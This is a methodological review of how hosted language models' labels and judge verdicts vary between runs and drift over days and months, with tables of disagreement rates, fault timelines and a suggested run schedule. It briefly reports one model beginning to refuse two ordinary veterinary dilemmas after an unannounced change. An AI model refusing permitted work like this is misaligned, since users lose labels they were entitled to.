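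Atil and colleagues calculated the best possible accuracy by counting a question as right if at least one of the ten runs answered it correctly. For the worst possible accuracy, they counted it as wrong if at least one run got it wrong. These are some of the results with solved examples in the prompt:

| Model and test | Best possible | Median run | Worst possible | Same answer in all ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
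| GPT-4o, following directions | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 88% | 69% | 44% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, college mathematics | 85% | 54.5% | 22% | 25% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, college mathematics | 75% | 31.5% | 3% | 7% |

The gap between best and worst possible accuracy is the share of questions that a model answered correctly in some runs and wrongly in others. Over ten runs, Mixtral got three of the 100 mathematics questions right every time, 25 wrong every time, and 72 right only some of the time. It gave the same wrong answer in every run on four of the 25 and varied its wrong answer on the other 21, so its answer changed at least once on 93 questions.

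No single run scored close to 75% or 3%. To reach 75%, someone would have to know the right answers already and pick the best of ten responses to each question. The gap between the best and worst possible accuracy also widens with more runs. A model that guessed at random among four options would score about 25% in every run, but after ten runs its best possible accuracy would be 94% and its worst about zero. Atil and colleagues confuse the two measures in their discussion, where they give Mixtral's 72-point gap as an example of the difference between runs.

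The 15-point difference occurred between real runs, but small tests make differences that large more likely. If Mixtral had a 50% chance of answering each of those 72 questions correctly and its errors were independent, the highest and lowest scores from ten runs of the 100-question test would typically differ by about 13 points.

When Atil and colleagues ran the smaller Llama 3 on their own machines, without the techniques providers use to speed up their models, it gave the same results every time. They give no dates for the hosted runs, so some of the variation could be drift. All five models are now old.

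### Fourteen current deployments

Suzuki ran the most detailed test of current models in October 2026. It covered seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes. Each of the 70 prompts contained public documents about a blood glucose meter, between 12,000 and 500,000 characters long, and one requirement from official guidance. The model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", explain its choice and quote its evidence.

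Every deployment received every prompt five times on each of two consecutive days, with reasoning set to the provider's default. On the first day, the five runs took between 19 and 67 minutes, so the within-day figures describe changes within about an hour. They don't show whether labels differ between a quiet night and a busy afternoon.

These are the first-day results. The middle columns count the prompts, out of 70, on which at least one run differed from another:

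| Deployment | Label | Cited passages | Full reply | Disagreement rate for labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 | 13.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI API | 14 | 20 | 70 | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Azure | 10 | 15 | 70 | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 | 4.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Bedrock | 14 | 42 | 70 | 10.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude API | 13 | 42 | 70 | 9.1% |
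| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 | 8.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Bedrock | 10 | 28 | 70 | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Agent Platform | 1 | 3 | 61 | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 3 | 52 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Agent Platform | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0% |

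Ten of the 14 deployments changed at least one label. Many of the changes were to or from "Cannot determine". For Claude Haiku 5.5, every prompt with a changed label got that answer in at least one run. Claude Opus 5.5, through the Claude API, switched between "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" on three prompts without ever answering "Cannot determine".

The OpenAI figures include replies with no readable answer, which Suzuki counted as changes. The four OpenAI deployments returned 39 of these in 2,800 requests over both days.

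The quoted evidence changed more often than the label in 12 of the 14 deployments, and equally often in the other two. Through the Claude API, Claude Haiku 5.5 kept the same label on 57 prompts but cited different passages on 30 of them. Suzuki's lenient test counted two quotations as the same passage if they overlapped by even one character. Experts who check the model's work read the quoted passages, so two experts could receive the same label with different evidence for it.

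Shorter prompts reduced label changes but did not eliminate them. Suzuki also sent prompts of about 8,000 characters that contained only the six passages most relevant to the requirement. GPT-6 Luna still changed its label on seven of 49 such prompts through each route.

### One model, two routes

Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more consistent through Amazon Bedrock than through Anthropic's own API, with the same model version and settings. Its full reply changed on two prompts through Bedrock and on 31 through Anthropic's API. The differences in replies and cited passages were too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the difference in labels, which changed on none of the prompts through Bedrock and on four through Anthropic's API.

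Suzuki found no clear difference in labels between routes for the other six models. The two GPT-6 Luna rows in the table were measured three days apart, so they don't compare the routes fairly. When Suzuki sent 20 short prompts through both routes on the same day, labels changed on two prompts through OpenAI's API and on one through Azure.

Prompt caching can also affect the reply. Providers often save their computations for the start of a prompt and reuse them when the same text arrives again. With Gemini 3.6 Flash through the Gemini API, two same-day replies differed 0.2% of the time if neither request used the cache, and 99.8% of the time if exactly one did. The labels were identical in every case. Suzuki found no link between caching and differences in replies for the OpenAI models.

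### Less reasoning, more changed labels

Suzuki set reasoning to its lowest level on the eight deployments that allowed less than the default, and the number of prompts with changed labels rose in seven of them. Users might expect the opposite, since a shorter reply gives small differences less room to grow. For GPT-6 Luna, the number rose from 14 to 42 through OpenAI's API and from 18 to 43 through Azure, where two runs then disagreed on about a third of the prompts.

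Some of the increase came from replies that hit the length limit before giving a readable answer, which happened in 53 of GPT-6 Luna's 1,400 requests. Over both days, these replies can account for at most about 8 of the roughly 20 percentage points by which its disagreement rate rose.

The reply format probably contributed. It put the label before the explanation, so a model that did no reasoning had to choose a label immediately. In a close case, a single random draw could decide the label. A model that reasons first can reason differently on each run and still arrive at the same label.

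### Batch invariance on and off

As a control, Suzuki sent the 70 prompts to Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, on a server with one GPU and batch-invariant software. All 700 replies over two days were identical to the last character for each prompt. A server that handles one request at a time might be steady anyway, so Suzuki then sent the prompts from eight senders at once, five times each, with batch invariance on and off. Another open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, took the same test with the 57 prompts short enough for it:

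| Model | Batch invariance | Prompts | Label changed | Passages changed | Full reply changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | on | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | off | 70 | 5 | 8 | 58 |
| Qwen3-32B | on | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | off | 57 | 4 | 24 | 50 |

Batching changed about 7% of labels over five runs at temperature 0. This is strong evidence that batching alone can change labels, since nothing else differed between the two settings. Batch invariance made Gemma's test take 18% longer, 66 minutes instead of 56.

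Changing the GPU model changed some labels even with batch invariance on. In a larger test of Suzuki's whole document-checking system, moving from one Nvidia GPU model to another changed 30 of 650 labels on identical prompts. Two machines with the new GPU model gave identical results.

### From one day to the next

For 12 of the 14 deployments, labels differed about as often between the two days as within one. GPT-6 Luna through Azure had a disagreement rate of 13.7% on the first day, 11.4% on the second and 12.8% between the days. The number of prompts on which it changed its label rose from 18 in the first five runs to 27 over all ten only because more runs give more chances for a change.

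The exceptions were the two Gemini 3.8 Flash deployments, which changed no labels within a day. But on one prompt through the Gemini API and two through Google's Agent Platform, all five replies gave one label on the first day and a different one on the second. If nothing had changed overnight and the runs were independent, the chance of this on any one prompt would be at most 1 in 512. Something about the system had probably changed, although the model identifier had not. Anyone who tested the model on only one day would have seen no label changes.

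Including these two, 12 of the 14 deployments changed at least one label. The other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 through Bedrock and Gemini 3.6 Flash through the Gemini API, gave the same labels in all ten runs.

Suzuki did not measure accuracy, so the steadiest deployments may not be the most accurate. The documents were all of one kind, and the requests all came from one region. Suzuki is the inventor on a patent application for the document-checking system used as the control, and works for GFLOPS, which sells it. GFLOPS therefore benefits if hosted models look unreliable. Suzuki promises to release all the prompts and replies, which would let others check the counts.

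### Models as judges

Many AI leaderboards use a language model to judge which of two replies is better. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four such judges at temperature 0, all through Google Cloud. On the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 leaderboards, each judge compared replies from ten models with those of an older GPT-4 model and chose a winner or a tie. On a third leaderboard, MT-Bench, it scored each reply from 1 to 10. Each judge assessed the same replies ten times.

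Ayyagari's flip rate is the disagreement rate between two runs. For MT-Bench, it counts how often two runs differed on which of two models scored higher, or on whether they tied:

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
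| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge in the study, gave more than one verdict on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons over the ten runs. On those comparisons, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. This rate is high partly because it covers only comparisons whose verdict changed. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so if one run differs from the other nine, nine pairs disagree, or 20%. An even split gives 56%, and if all splits between two verdicts were equally common, the average would be 41%.

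The corresponding figure was between 34% and 40% for every judge, even Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed its verdict on only about 19 of 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons. The judges differed much more in how many verdicts they changed than in how evenly those verdicts split.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's changed verdicts mostly cancelled out in the totals. Its top model, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Lower in the ranking, it reversed the order of two Llama models in four of the ten AlpacaEval 2 runs, because their average scores were almost equal.

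Rankings sometimes changed between runs even when few verdicts did. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed very few verdicts, but two models were nearly tied for fifth place on Arena-Hard, so the top five differed in at least 36% of pairs of runs. The top three based on Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts differed in at least 51% of pairs.

Each judge needed about 18 hours for the whole test. If there were no long breaks, all ten runs fell within a day, but Ayyagari doesn't give the gaps between them. The true disagreement rates may be higher than the table shows because Ayyagari did not prevent the platform from returning stored answers, which could account for some of Claude Haiku 4.5's consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform permits, so its figures may not apply at the default setting. Ayyagari works at Google, which makes one of the judges and runs the platform that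 served all four.

### APIs and chat windows

Most of these measurements used APIs, but many people label items by pasting them into a chat window. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions through the API and the chat window to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used nine tests, with five runs each. On average, two runs agreed on 96.9% of the questions through the API and 94.8% through the chat window.

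All seven systems were less consistent in the chat window. The drop ranged from 0.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.6 points for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The largest drop on a single test was on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to. GPT-5.4 Thinking's agreement on that test fell from 95.9% to 77.5%.

Much of the difference may come from the long hidden instructions that chat products place before the user's message. Approximate copies of some of these instructions are publicly available. When Wang and colleagues added these copies to their API requests, agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat window's level. The two routes are only roughly comparable, though, because a provider may run a different version of the model behind its chat window.

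The study ran from March to May 2026. To stay within the providers' limits, the researchers sent at most 150 questions every three hours, so repeated runs could easily have been more than a day apart. The figures may therefore include some drift.

### Why the figures differ

Answers change much more often between runs when the questions are harder. In Atil and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of the questions about following directions, but on only 50% of the mathematics questions. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern through the API. On ARC, a science test where the systems averaged 99% accuracy, two runs agreed at least 99% of the time for every system. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge where they averaged about 50%, agreement was between 84.6% and 92.7%.

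The same judge can disagree with itself more often when the choices are close. In a pilot study, Ayyagari had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare replies from two closely related Gemini models, and two runs disagreed 2.9% of the time. In the main study, where Haiku compared a wide range of models with the older GPT-4, the rate was 0.13%. The pilot also used fewer prompts and a different reply format, which may explain part of the difference.

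Two runs that chose labels at random would disagree more often as the number of labels grew, from 50% of the time with two labels to 67% with three and 90% with ten. In practice, how clearly the labels differ can matter more than how many there are. The judge in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* had four labels for one question and five for another, and when rerun it gave the same label 93% to 97% of the time for both.

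Replacing the label names with neutral codes, while keeping the definitions, lowered the judge's agreement with its original labels to a kappa of about 0.56, compared with at least 0.90 when the original prompt was rerun. A figure for run-to-run variation therefore applies only to the prompt used to measure it.

Temperature can affect labels less than users expect. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), the kappa between runs of DeepSeek-V4 Pro stayed between about 0.77 and 0.80 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1. At 1.5, the highest setting, the runs failed completely. Suzuki's Gemini deployments did not apply the temperature setting, yet nearly all their labels stayed the same, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed some labels even at temperature 0. The amount of reasoning and the route had clearer effects in Suzuki's study.

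The studies measure agreement in different ways. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged Arena-Hard ten times, any two runs gave the same verdict 95.1% of the time on average, but all ten gave the same verdict only 87.5% of the time. GPT-4o's 50% on college mathematics is the share of questions on which all runs agreed. If its answers to the other questions split about as evenly as Gemini's verdicts did where its runs disagreed, two runs would agree on roughly 80% of all the questions.

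Wang and colleagues count two runs as agreeing if both are right or both are wrong, so their measure misses changes from one wrong answer to another. Mixtral would count as perfectly consistent on 21 of the 93 mathematics questions where its answer changed, because it was wrong every time.

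## What changes over days, weeks and months

Two of Suzuki's deployments returned the same labels in every run within a day, but a few labels changed overnight, although the model identifiers stayed the same. Longer gaps between runs allow more drift, which has four main causes. The provider may point an alias at a new version, or change the software that runs a fixed version. A fault may damage some replies until someone fixes it. Changes in demand over the day and the week may also affect how the machines compute a reply.

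These causes affect agreement differently. Suppose a model labels 1,000 items identically in every run, and then a new version permanently changes 50 of the labels. Runs from before and after the switch disagree on 5% of the items, but runs from the same version still agree completely. If a fault instead gives a wrong label to a random 5% of requests, two runs made during the fault disagree on about 9.5% of the items, because different items go wrong in each. An effect of demand would come and go, so a Monday morning run would match other Monday morning runs better than Sunday night runs.

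Error rates are less useful for telling the causes apart. A fault usually raises the error rate while it lasts. A new version may raise or lower it, or leave it unchanged if its effects cancel out.

### When a name points to a new version

An alias can start pointing to a different model without any action by the user, as `chat-latest` did twice in the summer of 2026. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 through an alias twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

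Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, followed GPT models for 18 months on one task, predicting a material's bandgap from its chemical formula. The bandgap, measured in electronvolts (eV), helps determine how well a material conducts electricity. Since the predictions are numbers, the study reports the root mean square error (RMSE), a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large ones:

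| Model | Mean RMSE | Largest deviation from the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned GPT model | 0.84 eV | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% |

Venugopal and colleagues trace GPT-4o's 43% jump, about 0.8 eV, to a change in OpenAI's endpoint on 20 November 2024. A jump that large on a known date is unlikely to be ordinary variation. Some of the 9% to 19% in the other three figures could be ordinary run-to-run variation. Each figure is the most extreme result of the whole period, so it tends to grow with the number of tests, and there is no figure for how much the RMSE varied between runs on the same day.

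*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items repeatedly over several weeks before the US midterm elections. For most of the models, scores of presidential actions given 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62, which was less than the differences between models on the same day. Mistral's difference rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because its system changed once in the middle of the month.

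All the models also showed a jump after just one day. The study attributes this to differences in item order between days, since one more day of news could hardly change a verdict on actions taken months earlier. Comparisons over time should therefore keep the item order fixed whenever several items share a request or conversation.

Using a snapshot prevents a silent switch only while the provider keeps that snapshot available. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models whether, and how much, to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The study made 248,400 requests over 13 months. The first test, in September 2025, used four models. A year later, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the route that the study used. Notice periods ranged from zero to six months, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider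 had not kept to its own notice period.

The successors of these models still favoured founders from elite universities, but by different amounts. In one case the preference moved from the size of the investment to the decision whether to invest. A team replacing a retired snapshot should therefore expect some labels to change even if the new model has the same general tendencies.

### The prime numbers of 2023

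The best-known report of drift is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many people took the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

All 500 numbers were prime, so the accuracy was the share of numbers that the model called prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these prime too, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the models' behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence of a lost ability, because none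 of the four versions had usually done the necessary calculation.

GPT-4 called 488 of the 500 numbers prime in March and 12 in June, so counting the labels would have revealed the change immediately.

A balanced test would have prevented the false impression of a collapse, but its error rate could have hidden the switch. Suppose each version had called composites prime exactly as often as it did primes:

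| Version of GPT-4 | Primes called prime | Composites called prime | Error rate on all 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | 488 of 500 | 488 of 500 | 50% |
| June 2023 | 12 of 500 | 12 of 500 | 50% |

The error rate would have stayed at 50% while at least 95% of the labels changed. Comparing the two versions' labels would have revealed the switch even without reference labels, since they agreed on at most 4.8% of items. For comparison, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites two figures, 2.8% and 7.0%, from the same research team for how often a version disagreed with itself when asked again.

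In a later version of the paper, which added composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. If half of the numbers were composite and the results on primes were the same as in the earlier version, the March version of GPT-4 must have classified about 70% of the composites correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor found much lower accuracy on composites, perhaps because theirs were harder. They used only products of two primes and left out numbers with a factor below 30, so the model could not rely on shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The March version may therefore have had some ability to recognise easy composites, and the change was probably more than a switch from one fixed answer to another.

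The format of the replies also changed. GPT-4's average reply to a prime question shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version skipped the reasoning that the prompt asked for. In March, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to the correct answer. The scoring used the first answer, so scoring the last line would have given a lower error rate.

On a programming test, the share of GPT-4's replies that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. One likely reason is that the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test could not run code with those marks. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody had checked whether the code inside the marks was correct. An unreadable label is the same kind of problem, which can appear overnight when an alias moves to a new version.

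The same paper found little change on another task, a set of 467 visual puzzles. Both models improved by about two percentage points, and more than 90% of the outputs were identical in March and June. Even so, GPT-4 got some puzzles wrong in June that it had solved in March.

### Changes behind a fixed identifier

Anthropic's policy is that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID" (quoted in Huang, 2026, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*). Anthropic describes the effects of changes to the surrounding software as minor.

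Huang found larger effects in a study of whether models approve or oppose actions in moral dilemmas. The study compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, under the same identifier and with reasoning off. The influence of the answers' printed order on the model's choice fell from 0.176 to 0.091, on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible influence. The effect of asking "do you oppose?" instead of "do you approve?" was 0.273 both times.

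In August the model also began refusing to answer two dilemmas about veterinary practice. With reasoning set to low, it wrote out some reasoning in 59% of its June replies but none of its August replies. Huang found no notice of these changes and could not identify their cause.

The fall in the first measure is uncertain because it comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, although two larger comparisons showed similar falls. The June and August requests also differed slightly, because the command-line program that sent them added the date and its own version number, both of which the model could read. Neither point easily explains the new refusals, which a user sorting similar items would notice as a sudden rise in missing labels.

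Facchini also found that a model's behaviour had changed while its identifier stayed the same. The one model still available under its 2025 name favoured founders from elite universities about four fifths as strongly as it had a year earlier, and its overall pattern of bias was significantly different. The first two tests were a year apart, so nobody can tell when the change happened or whether it was gradual.

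A third case is more dramatic but less convincing. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` to evaluate an AI agent that adapts to feedback. A measure of the evaluator's influence averaged 1.18 over eight repetitions in May 2026. In June, the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight repetitions. The study calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation, but a change in the serving software or an error in the study's own program could also produce eight exact zeros. Reading the evaluator's raw replies would be a good way to check.

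### Faults

In the late summer of 2025, three faults damaged some of Claude's replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail:

| Fault | Main models affected | Dates on Anthropic's own API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer prompts | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| Servers gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
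| A compiler bug could drop the most probable token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 August to 12 September |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, or eight requests in a run of 1,000 items. Even if all eight labels had changed from right to wrong, the error rate would have risen by only 0.8 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation with a standard deviation of 0.56 points. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. If a tenth of those had changed from right to wrong, the error rate would have risen by 1.6 points.

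The problem also affected users unevenly. Once the wrong kind of server had handled a request, it was likely to handle follow-up requests too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, while others noticed nothing. Errors that cluster like this make error rates vary more than the formula for independent errors predicts.

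The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. A program that extracts labels could have detected this as a rise in unreadable answers, even without reference labels.

The third fault could remove the top token even if its probability was 99%, so it could change labels that rounding would not. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. If labels start to change on items that had been steady over many runs, the cause is more likely to be a fault or a new version than ordinary variation.

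Only the first fault reached platforms other than Anthropic's own API, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. A user who sent the same items through Bedrock and Anthropic's API in late August might have seen their outputs diverge, and could have ruled out a new model version as the cause.

Anthropic's own tests at first missed the problem users were reporting, because its evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic has promised more sensitive tests that run continuously on the systems its customers use.

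Explanations reached users late. On 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began, Willison (2025) quoted a notice that gave the dates of the faults. He also mentioned an earlier fault that had affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), links to the full explanation only on 17 September. Anyone who compared labels from July and August at the time had no public record to consult, so rechecking a provider's incident pages some weeks after a session is worthwhile.

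### Busy hours and quiet hours

People use chat systems most during working hours and least at night and at weekends. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers might save computation at busy times, for example by sending some requests to a compressed version of the model. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Demand could still affect labels unintentionally, since busier machines may process larger batches and batch size affects rounding.

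A three-month study collected 6,930 replies to one physics question from a fixed GPT-4o snapshot. The average score was 0.632 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.260. The scores showed no significant upward or downward trend, and the weekly averages stayed close to the overall mean.

To look for rhythms, Tschisgale and Wulff averaged the ten scores in each time slot and applied Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves and measures the strength of each. Six waves passed their test for significance, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. They attribute 20.3% of the variance in the slot averages to these waves and conclude that the model's performance follows daily and weekly rhythms.

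The test is too likely to find a rhythm by chance. The researchers shuffled the series 1,000 times to see how strong a wave at each frequency would be by chance, then set each frequency's threshold so that 5% of the shuffled series would pass it. The analysis covered 88 frequencies, so about four should pass even if there is no rhythm. The paper describes no correction for this. If the frequencies were independent, six or more would pass by chance about 28% of the time.

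The periods don't fit a daily rhythm very well either. There was no peak at 24 hours. The researchers explain that a daily rhythm whose strength varies over the week would instead produce waves of about 21 and 28 hours. The 21.0-hour wave fits, but the 30.9-hour wave does not, which they attribute to the method's limited resolution.

The total variance is the strongest evidence against the claim that rhythms contribute a fifth of it. Individual replies have a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten should have a variance of 0.260²/10, or about 0.0068, even if nothing changes over time. The published strengths of the six waves add up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the total, the whole series has a variance of about 0.0069, and random differences between replies account for almost all of it. If rhythms had contributed a fifth, the total would have been about 0.0085.

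With 702 time slots, the variance estimate is accurate to within about 10%, so a weak rhythm could still be present. The 20.3% is high because it is the sum of only the waves that passed the test. The weakest of the six accounts for 3% of the variance, and any six waves at least that strong would total at least 18%, even in pure noise.

The study therefore gives little evidence that GPT-4o's answers depended on the hour or the weekday. It covers one question and one model, so it can't rule out such effects for other questions or models. Its advice to spread requests evenly over a full week is still a sensible precaution for anyone estimating a long-run average.

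### Months with little change

Some models give nearly the same results months later. Pereira and Garcia (2026), in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, ran a fixed GPT-5.4 snapshot on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, in April and May 2026 and again in August. The outcome was the same on 97.6% of the problems. One problem went from fail to pass and three went from pass to fail, which lowered the pass rate from 93% to 92%.

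The four changes are few enough to be ordinary run-to-run variation, but there were no repeated runs on the same day to compare them with. The high pass rate also limited how much could change, since two runs with error rates of about 7% and 8% must agree on at least 85% of the problems.

In an earlier check on 30 of the problems, the pass rate rose from 63% to 77% in June, but this may not reflect a change in the model, because the sample included all 11 problems it had failed the first time. Some of those failures were probably bad luck, and a model tends to pass some of these problems on a second attempt even if it hasn't changed. A set of items for detecting drift should not consist mainly of items that the model got wrong in a single earlier run.

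Huang also sent identical prompts to three models again after gaps of days or weeks, at a temperature of 1. The stance in this table is a model's average position on the dilemmas, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Model | Gap | Answers compared | Same answer | Change in average stance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | four weeks | 2,981 | 97.5% | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | two weeks | 5,440 | 98.8% | −0.002 |
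| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 to 14 days | 5,251 | 85.6% | +0.001 |

GPT-5.6 Luna changed 755 answers, but its average stance hardly moved. The changes were probably ordinary variation rather than drift. Steady drift should have lowered agreement as the gap between runs grew, but agreement was 85.7% after about 14 days and 82.5% after about three days (from only 126 answers).

Radiology tests give more evidence of change. Gupta, Virostko and Kaufmann tested hosted models monthly, and their 2025 study found measurable changes in performance, according to Tschisgale and Wulff. Its title mentions both "fluctuating performance" and "decreasing discordance over time". Monthly scores can fluctuate without any drift, so the size of the changes is meaningful only when compared with the differences between tests in the same month.

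These results are compatible because the models changed in different ways and the tasks differed in sensitivity. GPT-5.4 solved most of the programming problems easily, so a small shift in its probabilities would rarely change an outcome. Huang's measures of bias depend mostly on dilemmas where the model is almost equally likely to give either answer, so a small shift can change many answers. A team that tests for drift only on easy items may miss changes that affect difficult ones.

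### When the people change

Rising standards among users may explain why they often complain that a model has got worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models. They kept only votes on models with fixed versions, which left 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. They also found a rise when they compared earlier and later votes by the same voter.

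A provider could have changed how it served a fixed version, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked whether the models' answers had become longer or shorter. The main snapshots, including two early versions of GPT-4, showed only small trends. Eight models passed a strict test for stable length, and votes on pairs of these models still became harsher, by 1.16 points a month. Checking length is useful because it requires no reference labels and can reveal new hidden instructions or a new output limit, but it can't detect a switch between labels of similar length.

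Voters' preferences between models were much steadier. In 2024, people judged the same models more harshly, with votes for "both are bad" rising by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

Reference labels can also change over time. If reviewers judge a model's answers afresh in every session, stricter reviewers will raise the measured error rate even if the model has not changed. Using the same reference labels throughout avoids this. Pairwise agreement between the model's own runs does not depend on the reviewers.

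## Designing runs that separate drift from ordinary variation

Several studies that followed models for months did not repeat runs on the same day, so ordinary variation could explain some of the changes they found. Researchers have to plan these repeats before they start, because they can't collect more runs from a past week.

### Sessions on several days in each week

Before the first run, the user should freeze the items, the prompt, the settings and the program that extracts the labels. The runs should then be minutes, days and weeks apart. One workable schedule has five sessions in a week, on different weekdays and at different hours, with two runs in each session. A few weeks later, the user repeats the whole block on the same weekdays and at the same hours. The 20 runs form 190 pairs:

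| Pairs of runs | Number of pairs | Possible sources of disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same session | 10 | ordinary run-to-run variation |
| Different sessions in the same week | 80 | ordinary variation and changes between days or hours |
| Different weeks | 100 | ordinary variation, changes between days or hours, and changes between weeks |

If disagreement is higher only for runs from different weeks, the system probably changed between the two blocks. If it is already higher between days of the same week and rises no further between weeks, the labels vary from day to day.

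Running one session per week cannot separate drift from ordinary day-to-day variation. Suppose a provider moves requests among several groups of machines that produce slightly different labels. Runs on one Monday agree closely with each other but differ on many labels from runs on a Monday four weeks later. This looks like drift over a month, but runs on the day after the first session might have differed just as much. Always testing on Monday at 9 a.m. rules out differences between weekdays as the cause, but it provides no runs from different days of the same week to compare.

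Testing models on only two days can mislead. *GardenBench* (2026) tested models every day and found that all of their scores fluctuated slightly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 17 August 2026, but lower on 23 and 26 August. Someone who tested only on 17 and 23 August could have concluded that the ranking had reversed.

A model's output can change overnight. Suzuki also compared the full replies from the two Gemini 3.8 Flash deployments whose labels changed overnight. Two replies to the same prompt differed 1% to 9% of the time within a day and 18% to 52% of the time between days. Spreading runs across different hours and weekdays also guards against daily and weekly rhythms in performance. Tschisgale and Wulff reported such rhythms for GPT-4o, although their significance test was likely to find some by chance.

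### What to log

For every request, the user should save the time and time zone, the route, the settings, the token counts, any errors or retries, and the raw reply. The user can then run a corrected extraction program on the raw replies without resending the requests.

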